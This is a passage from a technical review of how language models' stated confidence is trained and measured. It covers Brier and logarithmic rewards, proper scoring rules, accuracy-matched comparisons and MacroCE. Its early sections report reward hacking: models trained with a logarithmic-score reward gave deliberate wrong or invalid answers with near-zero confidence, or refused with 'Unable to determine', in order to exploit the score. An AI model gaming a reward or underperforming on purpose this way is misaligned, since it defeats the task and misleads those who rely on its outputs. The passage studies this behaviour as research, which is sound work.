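A larger bonus for correct answers would reduce the problem but not remove it. Damani and colleagues prove that removing the problem requires that, at every confidence $p$, the bonus be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

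Training with the logarithmic version doesn't always lead models to give wrong answers with confidence 0. It did in a small guessing game built by Damani and colleagues, in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The model can also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Models trained with the logarithmic version gave invalid answers almost every time and had an accuracy of 0%, while those trained with the Brier version reached 34.4%. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached 59.5%, only slightly below the Brier version's 62.1%, and there was no sign that the model was giving wrong answers to exploit the score.

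Tan and colleagues did find deliberate mistakes on a similar version of HotpotQA, using a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. These are its accuracies after training on each reward:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

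With the double-weight Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up mainly where it was likely to fail. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, but on another the double-weight Brier score barely reduced it. Tan and colleagues also lowered the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19, so that the bad incentive applies only to answers with less than a 1-in-203 chance of being right. Accuracy then stayed close to that of the model trained only on correctness.

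*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model with a correctness reward plus a logarithmic reward often taught it to refuse to answer. In the paper's example, the model answers an algebra problem with "Unable to determine" and a confidence of 0.001.

### Results of training on the combined reward

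In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so that the model's uncertainty would vary. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer.

They compared the result with the untrained model and with one trained only on correctness. They also tried pairing the correctness-trained model with a classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether each answer was right. The last column below is accuracy minus the Brier score, which equals the average combined reward.

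| Test and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy − Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Correctness, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| **Six other tests** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
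| Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Correctness, with classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Combined reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The model trained only on correctness has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, as would a model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The combined reward removed this uniform certainty but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. Most of the improvement in the Brier score on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.21, came from lower confidence overall, since a constant confidence of 62.1% would have scored 0.235. The remaining 0.025 reflects some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

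On the six other tests, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, the combined reward was clearly better than the alternatives, but the model trained with it was still far from calibrated. Its Brier score averaged 0.21, whereas a constant confidence equal to its accuracy on each test would have averaged 0.17. Nobody would know those accuracies in advance, but the gap indicates how much room for recalibration remained.

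The ranking reverses on one of the six tests, CommonsenseQA, where both models get about 91% of the questions right. The correctness-trained model scores 0.09 on both ECE and the Brier score, while the model trained on the combined reward scores 0.30 and 0.17. Damani and colleagues call the first model's good calibration spurious, because its usual extreme confidence happens to suit an easy test. The other model's confidences are better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50, but they are much too low. A user who took the stated confidences at face value would therefore be better served by the overconfident model on this test, as the Brier scores indicate.

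The combined reward's advantage was also less clear when training used mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, it cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but adding a classifier gave the same ECE and a better Brier score (0.15 against 0.17). Outside mathematics, a classifier trained on squared error matched the combined reward's Brier score of 0.28 and had slightly higher accuracy.

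The HotpotQA result held for two other models. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, and each lost less than one point of accuracy. Asking for an analysis of uncertainty accounted for only a small part of the original improvement. Adding that request to the Qwen2.5 model trained on correctness lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by adding a confidence taken from the reasoning to the one stated for the answer.

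### The same reward as a metric

Accuracy minus the correctness Brier score can also compare finished models. For the four invented models in the worked cases, it gives:

| Model | Accuracy | Correctness Brier | Accuracy − Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.151 | **0.650** |
| B | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.360 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.185 | 0.315 |
| D | 0.615 | 0.104 | 0.511 |

Model A now ranks ahead of D, which guesses on half the exam. Unlike the correctness Brier score, this metric also rises when D studies the material it had been guessing on, from 0.511 to 0.691, and falls when A replaces 40 of its answers with deliberate mistakes, from 0.650 to 0.48.

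The full-distribution Brier score also ranks A first and D second, but it places C slightly ahead of B. With four options and the unused probability spread evenly, it is equivalent to giving a bonus of half a point per correct answer instead of a full point. Half a point is enough with four options because a model that reports its true probability $p$ has an expected score of $p^2 - p/2$, which rises with $p$ above 0.25, and the most likely of four options has at least that probability. Open questions have no such minimum, so they need the full point.

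The result is a single number that mixes accuracy and confidence. Model A gains 0.185 over model D from accuracy and loses 0.047 because D has a better Brier score. The total doesn't show which model is better calibrated.

### Five proper scoring rules as rewards

The reward needs no correctness bonus when a model forecasts events it can't influence. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used such events to compare five strictly proper scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news and tested it on another 965. Each training run used the same data and settings but a different reward.

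Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they tried the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$, where $p$ is the forecast. The other two rules average the cost of decisions over many thresholds, as the Brier score does, but with unequal weights. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near 0.5. In the table, lower is better except for AUROC:

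| Reward | Brier | Logarithmic score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | **0.5132** | **0.043** | 0.741 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | 0.5185 | 0.057 | **0.751** |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with the Brier reward improved the Brier score by 0.0213 over the untrained model, with a 95% interval from 0.0118 to 0.0314. The logarithmic reward improved it by 0.0207, with an interval from 0.0116 to 0.0304. These intervals are good evidence that training helped, but the two trained models differ by only 0.0005.

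It also disappeared when Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three random seeds. The average Brier score was then 0.1651 with the logarithmic reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward, and the average AUROC was 0.7395 with both. The Brier scores of the models trained with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gaps between the best four rules in the table. The logarithmic reward still gave a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although its worst run (0.063) was higher than the best Brier run (0.059).

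Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate forecast errors into bias, noise and lack of information. They estimated that, across the three seeds, the Brier-trained models had more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models had less bias and noise. These estimates depend on the statistical model's assumptions, but they suggest that models with similar total scores can make different kinds of error.

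Proper rules are therefore not interchangeable as training rewards. All of them give the ideal forecast the best expected score, but a model that can't reach it has to make some errors, and the rules penalize those errors differently. The clearest example is Beta(8,8), which barely penalizes errors at very low probabilities. That probably hurt its results on a test where only 28.5% of the events happened. Switching among the other four rules changed the Brier score much less than training on any of them did.

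The main comparison covers one model, with one run per rule. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs. The company's proprietary software produced the questions, which makes the experiment harder for outsiders to reproduce.

Tan and colleagues found a related effect in question answering. They compared rewards that all favour giving the most likely answer and reporting honest confidence in it, but that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. Lighter penalties for overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models. One of the rewards has the same formula as the score in the *BAS* benchmark. After training with that reward, their 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 33% of the easier problems in one mathematics set, compared with 51% after training with correctness minus the Brier score. An honest model's expected reward rises with $p$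 under both formulas, so a reward can create the right incentives and still train a model poorly.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

The usual training method applies one total reward to everything the model wrote, so a correct solution gets less reinforcement when the confidence stated after it is badly chosen. Several researchers have tried rewarding the solution and the confidence separately.

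Damani and colleagues tested a version in which a model already trained for correctness received the Brier reward only on its analysis and confidence. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0% instead of collapsing to 0%. But the model had mostly learned to lower its confidence. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, about what a constant confidence of 62% would get, and its AUROC was only 0.53.

Pavlenko and colleagues trained both parts at once, rewarding the solution for correctness and the confidence for its Brier score. They compared each confidence reward with an average to decide whether to reinforce it. One version took that average over all attempts at the same question, and another only over attempts that were also right, or also wrong. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

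| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 75.0% | 0.043 | 0.914 | **0.093** |
| Separate, average by correctness | **75.1%** | 0.032 | **0.917** | 0.094 |
| Separate, average over all attempts | 72.7% | **0.020** | 0.912 | 0.099 |

The third method has the best ECE but the worst accuracy, AUROC and Brier score. The first two methods are practically tied, with standard errors of about half a percentage point for accuracy and 0.002 for the Brier score. Separation did make the logarithmic score usable. When that score was applied only to the confidence, the model stopped refusing and eventually reached 76.7% accuracy, though it needed twice as many training steps.

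In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for separation. They argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. If the model is more confident in its better solutions, it can lower its average confidence by writing more of the worse ones. This possible conflict during training doesn't contradict the $p^2$ result, which concerns the best policy the model could end up with.

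Averaged over five mathematics tests, their method gave Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward. The accuracy gain is less certain than it looks, because much of it came from two AIME exams that have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as MATH-500, which has 500. Both methods got 90.2% on MATH-500.

Ma and colleagues' confidence reward is also not proper, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalizes the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and a target that mixes the correctness of the answer with the model's success rate on that question. Suppose the two are weighted equally and the model succeeds 70% of the time but can't tell which attempts are right. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the model does best by always stating 85% instead of 70%. Ma and colleagues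 report ECE and AUROC but no Brier score, so it is unclear whether their probabilities are better overall.

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) separated the two tasks without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions and, as a second task, on judging whether each of its solutions was right. They used the model's probability of answering "yes" as its confidence. Adding the second task improved Qwen3-8B's Brier score from 0.258 to 0.206 at almost the same accuracy.

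With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.3% and AUROC from 0.43 to 0.64, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.297 and the Brier score from 0.257 to 0.323. After temperature scaling of both models, the new method had the lower ECE, 0.079 against 0.102. The second task taught the small model to rank its answers better but made its raw confidences less reliable.

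## Comparisons that hold accuracy fixed

A model can improve its Brier score just by making fewer mistakes, even if its confidence is no better calibrated. This is the strongest objection to the common practice of using the Brier score to measure calibration. *ConfidenceBench*, for example, treats a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration. Several researchers have responded by matching models' accuracy before comparing them, or by giving right and wrong answers equal weight.

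### How accuracy enters ECE and the Brier score

As in the worked cases, a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$ has an ECE of $|a-q|$. Its correctness Brier score is

$$a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q),$$

which falls as accuracy rises whenever $q$ is above one half. If the model always says 90%, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers its ECE from 0.30 to 0.10 and its Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17.

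Yang and colleagues extend this to models whose confidence varies. Let $L_1$ be the average squared gap on right answers and $L_0$ the average on wrong ones. The Brier score is then $L_0 - a(L_0 - L_1)$. If two models have the same $L_1$ and $L_0$, the more accurate one gets the better score as long as mistakes have the larger squared gap, which is usual for overconfident models. The paper proves a similar result for ECE. Suppose two models have the same spread of confidence on right answers and the same spread on wrong ones, and both are overconfident in every bin. Their ECEs then differ by

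$$(\text{difference in accuracy}) \times (1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the mean confidence on right answers and $\mu_0$ the mean on wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues call this a confound, but for ECE that is debatable. If two models are both 90% confident, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their confidence is off by 10 and 30 points respectively. The more accurate model is better calibrated, because calibration is a relation between confidence and accuracy.

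The objection that the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration is harder to answer. A model that always assigns 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16, and one that always assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated.

### Three ways to match two models

Yang and colleagues propose accuracy-controlled evaluation, which computes ECE and the Brier score after matching two models in one of three ways.

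- **Shared outcomes.** Keep only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly. The two models then have the same accuracy on the remaining questions.
- **Reweighted outcomes.** Keep every question, but change how much the more accurate model's answers count until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. If the accuracies are $a_A$ and $a_B$, with $a_A$ the higher, each right answer of model A gets weight $a_B/a_A$ and each wrong one gets $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$. To go from 80% to 60%, right answers count 0.75 times and wrong ones twice.
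- **Shared candidates.** Pool the two models' answers to each question and have both models judge every answer in the pool.

The study compared eight pairs of models. Three pairs matched a small model with a large one from the same family: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The other five compared a model with itself, either with thinking on and off (three sizes of Qwen3) or with high and low reasoning effort (both sizes of GPT-OSS). The questions came from two factual datasets, FreshQA (600 questions) and TriviaQA (1,500), and three reasoning tests, GPQA Diamond (198), LiveBench (200) and MMLU-Pro (2,841). Confidence was a number the model stated, P(True), or the share of ten samples that agreed with the first.

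One result shows how much the choice of matching matters. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41.4% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 71.7%. With stated confidence, they had these scores:

| Comparison | Brier, 7B | Brier, 72B | ECE, 7B | ECE, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 0.312 | **0.205** | 0.328 | **0.206** |
| Reweighted outcomes | **0.312** | 0.387 | **0.328** | 0.400 |
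| Shared outcomes | **0.257** | 0.267 | **0.270** | 0.276 |
| Shared candidates | 0.279 | **0.183** | 0.284 | **0.186** |

The large model wins the unmatched comparison and the one with shared candidates. The small model wins clearly after reweighting and narrowly on shared outcomes.

### How often the rankings reversed

Before matching, the more accurate model in a pair tended to have the lower (better) ECE. Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45).

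Yang and colleagues count a reversal when the model with the better unmatched score has the worse matched score. In comparisons of small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% (8 of 15 comparisons), depending on the metric, the kind of confidence and the kind of matching. For thinking and non-thinking models, it reached 65% (13 of 20) when they used the Brier score with shared candidates and measured confidence by agreement among samples. Reversals were much rarer when accuracies differed by less than 10 points, but didn't become steadily more common as the difference grew beyond that.

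The effect also appeared with partial credit. On an instruction-following test and a programming test, Qwen2.5-72B had better scores than Qwen2.5-7B before matching but worse scores after matching by either shared or reweighted outcomes.

Of 720 comparisons, 265 showed a reversal. Some of these could be due to chance, since two models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. The paper checks this with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions 2,000 times, keeping both models' results on a question together, and repeats the comparison on each sample. The median reversal recurred in 91.9% of the samples, and 122 of the 265 recurred in at least 95%.

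A stricter test counts a reversal only if the unmatched and matched differences have opposite signs and each has a 95% interval that excludes zero. Each combination of model pair, dataset and kind of confidence could reverse under any of three kinds of matching. On the Brier score, 84 of 120 combinations reversed at least once in the original data, and 45 passed the stricter test. On ECE, 86 reversed at least once and 31 passed the stricter test.

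The published tables also contain errors. Every squared gap lies between 0 and 1, so reweighting can't change a Brier score by more than the difference in accuracy. About a tenth of the reweighted scores change by more than this. On FreshQA, for example, the Brier score of Qwen3-8B with thinking rises by 0.189, from 0.424 to 0.613, although the accuracies differ by only 0.093. None of these impossible changes are on MMLU-Pro, the largest test.

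Another problem with the GPT-OSS size comparison is that it reuses matched scores from a different comparison. Reweighting should leave the less accurate model's score unchanged, because its accuracy is the target. But on FreshQA the 20-billion-parameter model's Brier score rises from 0.442 to 0.476, which is the score from its comparison with its own low-effort version. The tables reuse scores this way on all five datasets. If the reversal rates were computed from these rows, a third of the small-against-large comparisons don't compare the two models at the same accuracy.

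### A test with two perfectly calibrated models

These errors could be corrected, but matching might give the wrong result even on perfect data. Of the two calibrated models above, one is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time, and the other is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. They should tie in a fair comparison of calibration.

Reweighting the stronger model to 60% accuracy leaves its confidence at 80%, so its ECE becomes 0.20, while the weaker model's ECE stays at 0. If the weaker model is instead reweighted to 80% accuracy, its ECE becomes 0.20 and the stronger model's stays at 0. The choice of target accuracy therefore determines which model appears better calibrated, since each has the lower ECE at its own accuracy.

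The problem also affects models whose confidence varies. Giving right answers less weight and wrong answers more lowers a calibrated model's weighted accuracy at every confidence level between 0 and 1, which makes the model overconfident at all of those levels. If two calibrated models differ in accuracy, reweighting to the lower accuracy always gives the less accurate model the better ECE, unless the more accurate one gives every answer a confidence of exactly 0 or 1.

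Comparing models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong fails in another way. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both models are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and only the stronger model is right on the other 20. The comparison drops those last 20, and both models have 75% accuracy on the 80 that remain. The stronger model's ECE on these is 0.05 and the weaker model's is 0.15, so this time the comparison favors the stronger model.

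Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default and shared outcomes as a check, and treat agreement between the two as a sign of a stable conclusion. The two methods disagree in this example, which would at least warn a reader, but they can also agree on a wrong conclusion. Suppose that on a harder test the stronger model is 50% confident and 50% right, and the weaker one is 30% confident and 30% right, again only on questions the stronger one also gets right. Reweighting gives an ECE of 0.20 for the stronger model and 0 for the weaker. On shared outcomes, accuracy is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, so the ECEs are 0.125 for the stronger model and 0.075 for the weaker. Both methods rate the weaker model as better calibrated, although both models are perfectly calibrated.

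The bootstrap doesn't protect against this, because it only measures sampling noise. In the first example, the stronger model's Brier score is better before reweighting (0.16 against 0.24) and worse after (0.28 against 0.24). On a long enough test, nearly every bootstrap sample would show that reversal.

### The defence of reweighting

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues justify reweighting by analogy with causal inference. Researchers who compare treated patients with untreated ones often reweight them so that both groups have, for example, the same mix of ages. In this analogy, the model corresponds to the treatment, correctness to age, and the squared gap to the patient's outcome.

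The analogy is imperfect because a patient's age is settled before treatment, while whether an answer is correct depends on which model gave it. Correctness is also part of the squared gap that the comparison is supposed to measure.

The appendix states that reweighting assumes confidence is distributed in a comparable way before and after the change in accuracy, both among right answers and among wrong ones. But a calibrated model wouldn't satisfy this assumption. If the questions became harder and its accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, it would have to lower its confidence to stay calibrated. Reweighting keeps the confidence at 80% and counts the mismatch as miscalibration.

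The algebra shows what such a score rewards. Suppose right answers have weight $w$, wrong ones have weight $v$, and an answer has chance $p$ of being right. The expected weighted penalty is

$$w\,p\,(1-c)^2 + v\,(1-p)\,c^2, \quad\text{which is smallest at}\quad c = \frac{wp}{wp + v(1-p)}.$$

For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, this equals $p$ only if $w = v$. With the weights 0.75 and 2, the best confidence for an answer that is 80% likely to be right is 60%. A reweighted Brier score is therefore not proper, and the confidence that scores best depends on the accuracy of the other model in the comparison.

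Comparing models on shared candidates avoids this fault, because both models judge the same answers and the Brier score is strictly proper again. Yang and colleagues treat this comparison as a diagnostic tool, but it has the best theoretical basis of the three. A model that knows more will still tend to do better on it.

Matching on outcomes is still useful for describing how confident two models were on questions they both got wrong. Yang and colleagues found that stated numbers and P(True) were often near the top of the scale even on these questions, while agreement among samples was less extreme. This helps compare kinds of confidence, but it can't show which model is better calibrated. The two models above are both calibrated, yet the stronger one is 80% confident in its mistakes and the weaker one only 60%.

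### Giving right and wrong answers equal weight

An older proposal needs no second model. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, introduced the macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE. It averages the gap between confidence and outcome separately over right and wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two averages:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-\mu_1) + \mu_0\bigr].$$

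Si and colleagues wanted a metric that would not hide rare mistakes in a very accurate model or reward a model for having medium confidence in every answer. Right answers contribute half of the metric's score, however many there are.

"Re-Examining Calibration: The Case of Question Answering" tested MacroCE on a system that finds passages in Wikipedia and extracts an answer from them. To see how accuracy affects each metric, the paper resampled the system's answers so that 10%, 50% or 90% were correct. Before recalibration, ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.34 to 0.08 as accuracy rose, while MacroCE stayed between 0.44 and 0.46. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.27 to 0.04 but MacroCE only from 0.44 to 0.43.

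MacroCE ignores accuracy in a sense. Any model with constant confidence scores exactly 0.5, so the two calibrated models tie. But a model that gives every answer 99% confidence and is right 10% of the time also scores 0.5. MacroCE depends only on the difference between mean confidence on right answers and mean confidence on wrong ones, so it measures separation rather than calibration.

MacroCE isn't proper either. On a long test with accuracy $a$, an answer with chance $p$ of being right contributes, in expectation, an amount proportional to

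$$\frac{p(1-c)}{a} + \frac{(1-p)c}{1-a}.$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so it is lowest at one end of the scale. The best report is 100% if $p$ is above the model's overall accuracy and 0% if it is below. In the earlier test with true chances of 0.9 and 0.3, the honest report has a MacroCE of 0.31. Reporting 100% and 0% instead lowers the MacroCE to 0.19 but worsens the correctness Brier score from 0.15 to 0.20.

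Si and colleagues chose absolute gaps over squared ones partly because, they argue, squared gaps favour confidence in the middle of the scale, which is less useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. They acknowledge that some applications need middling confidence to express real uncertainty.

Their new calibration method follows the same idea. It saves five versions of the system during training and assigns a confidence of 1 if enough of them agree with the final answer, and 0 otherwise. On Natural Questions, its MacroCE was 0.32 and its ECE was 0.33, compared with 0.43 and 0.05 for temperature scaling.

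The paper's baseline, which sets confidence to 1 for the most confident answers and 0 for the rest, suggests that some of this gain comes from using only 0 and 1. The main results table lists the baseline's MacroCE as 0.53, but the appendix shows that this is its average error on right answers alone and that its MacroCE is 0.415. The baseline therefore does slightly better than temperature scaling (0.425) on this metric, as expected from the straight-line formula.

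Si and colleagues' best evidence for their approach is a study in which 20 annotators, five in each of four conditions, judged whether 100 of the system's answers were correct. Their F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers they accepted with the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 0.46 without any confidence shown, 0.54 with temperature-scaled confidence and 0.58 with the new method, even though temperature scaling had the better ECE. But the new method also draws on four earlier versions of the system, so the annotators may have benefited from better information rather than from seeing only 0 and 1. The task was also a yes-or-no judgement, for which a confidence like 70% is less useful.

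*When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the Brier score. It compares language models fine-tuned to classify texts with logistic regression, a simple statistical method known for good calibration. The language models sometimes looked better calibrated on ECE and the Brier score, which Fonseca and colleagues attribute to the models' many correct answers hiding overconfidence in their mistakes. The paper's Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence bin, showed much poorer calibration in the language models.

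This balancing changes what the score rewards. If right and wrong answers count equally in a bin with confidence $c$, the bin's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.5$ whatever the bin's accuracy. A model that says 90% and is right 90% of the time would score 0.41, and one that says 50% and is right half the time would score 0.25. Other unequal weights would move the best confidence elsewhere but, by the general formula above, would not make the score proper. Under equal weights, a very accurate model would therefore look badly calibrated even if its calibration were perfect, so the poor scores of the language models don't by themselves show overconfidence. The calibration curves that Fonseca and colleagues also report are better evidence, since they compare confidence with accuracy directly.

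The name "balanced Brier score" can cause confusion because *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) uses it for the average of two ordinary Brier scores, one for each class of kidney, without bins.

These are the results for the two calibrated models under each method, assuming equal weights for the Balanced Brier Score:

| Score | 80% confident, 80% right | 60% confident, 60% right |
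|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness Brier | **0.16** | 0.24 |
| ECE, reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.20 | **0** |
| ECE, reweighted to 80% accuracy | **0** | 0.20 |
| ECE, shared outcomes | **0.05** | 0.15 |
| MacroCE | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced Brier | 0.34 | **0.26** |

### Usefulness and self-knowledge

One reply to the objection is that a measure of how useful the probabilities are should reflect accuracy, because someone who relies on the 80%-accurate model will be misled less often than someone who relies on the 60%-accurate one. Flores and colleagues defend the Brier score this way, and Ferrer and Ramos's case for proper scores rests on the same view. This argument supports the full-distribution Brier score or the repaired loss of Lu and colleagues more than the correctness Brier score, which rewards lower accuracy once accuracy is below 50%.

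The reply doesn't help someone who only wants to know how well a model's confidence reflects whether its answers are right. A single Brier score is the wrong thing to report for that purpose, but matching outcomes is unnecessary, because Murphy's decomposition already splits the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the two calibrated models, reliability and resolution are both zero, and the entire difference of 0.08 is in the uncertainty term. The models are therefore equally well calibrated, and neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but one model is right more often.

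In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report the Brier score next to ECE, because the Brier score may mix accuracy with calibration. They add bin coverage, which is how many of the ten confidence bins contain any answers. If all the answers fall into one bin, they disregard both ECE and the Brier score, since confidence scores that close together can't help a programmer decide which code to check. This rule would rule out the scores of both calibrated models.

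Psychologists have dealt with the same problem in people. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out that someone who is good at a task has more information to base their confidence on, so better separation of right and wrong answers may only reflect better performance. The standard remedy is to compare $d'$, which measures how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case, with meta-$d'$, which is the $d'$ an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Both are in the same units, and the ratio meta-$d'$/$d'$ is 1 if the confidence uses all the available information.

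Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In one task, the models had to detect whether the word "the" was missing from a sentence. GPT-5's $d'$ was more than twice that of either other model, but its lead in the ratio was too small to clearly matter in practice. The ratio applies only to tasks with two possible answers, and researchers have recently disputed that it is fully independent of performance.

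For open questions, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses an information measure:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}.$$

The numerator is the information that confidence gives about whether an answer is right, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about whether it is right. The ratio is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. On TriviaQA, the ratio ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2, which answered 63% of questions correctly, to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, which answered 48% correctly. Dividing by the total uncertainty made almost no difference here because the four models' accuracies were fairly close to 50%. AUROC ranked the models in the same order.

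Cacioli's corrections show why comparisons that control for accuracy need reliable grading. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least. But the automatic grader had missed many right answers that came inside longer sentences, 53% of them for one model and 26% for another. With better grading, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, it fell from first to third on the information measure, and the ranking on that measure was no longer the exact reverse of the accuracy ranking. Wrong grades affect ECE and the Brier score too, but in a matched comparison they also change which answers get extra weight or are dropped.

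Dividing resolution by uncertainty in Murphy's decomposition gives a similar ratio. It is 9% for Model A from the worked cases and 56% for Model D. Some of that difference comes from the exam. D knows half the material and guesses on the rest, so the questions it is likely to get right are easy to distinguish from the others. On an exam with only the material it knows, D would state 98% confidence every time and its ratio would be zero.
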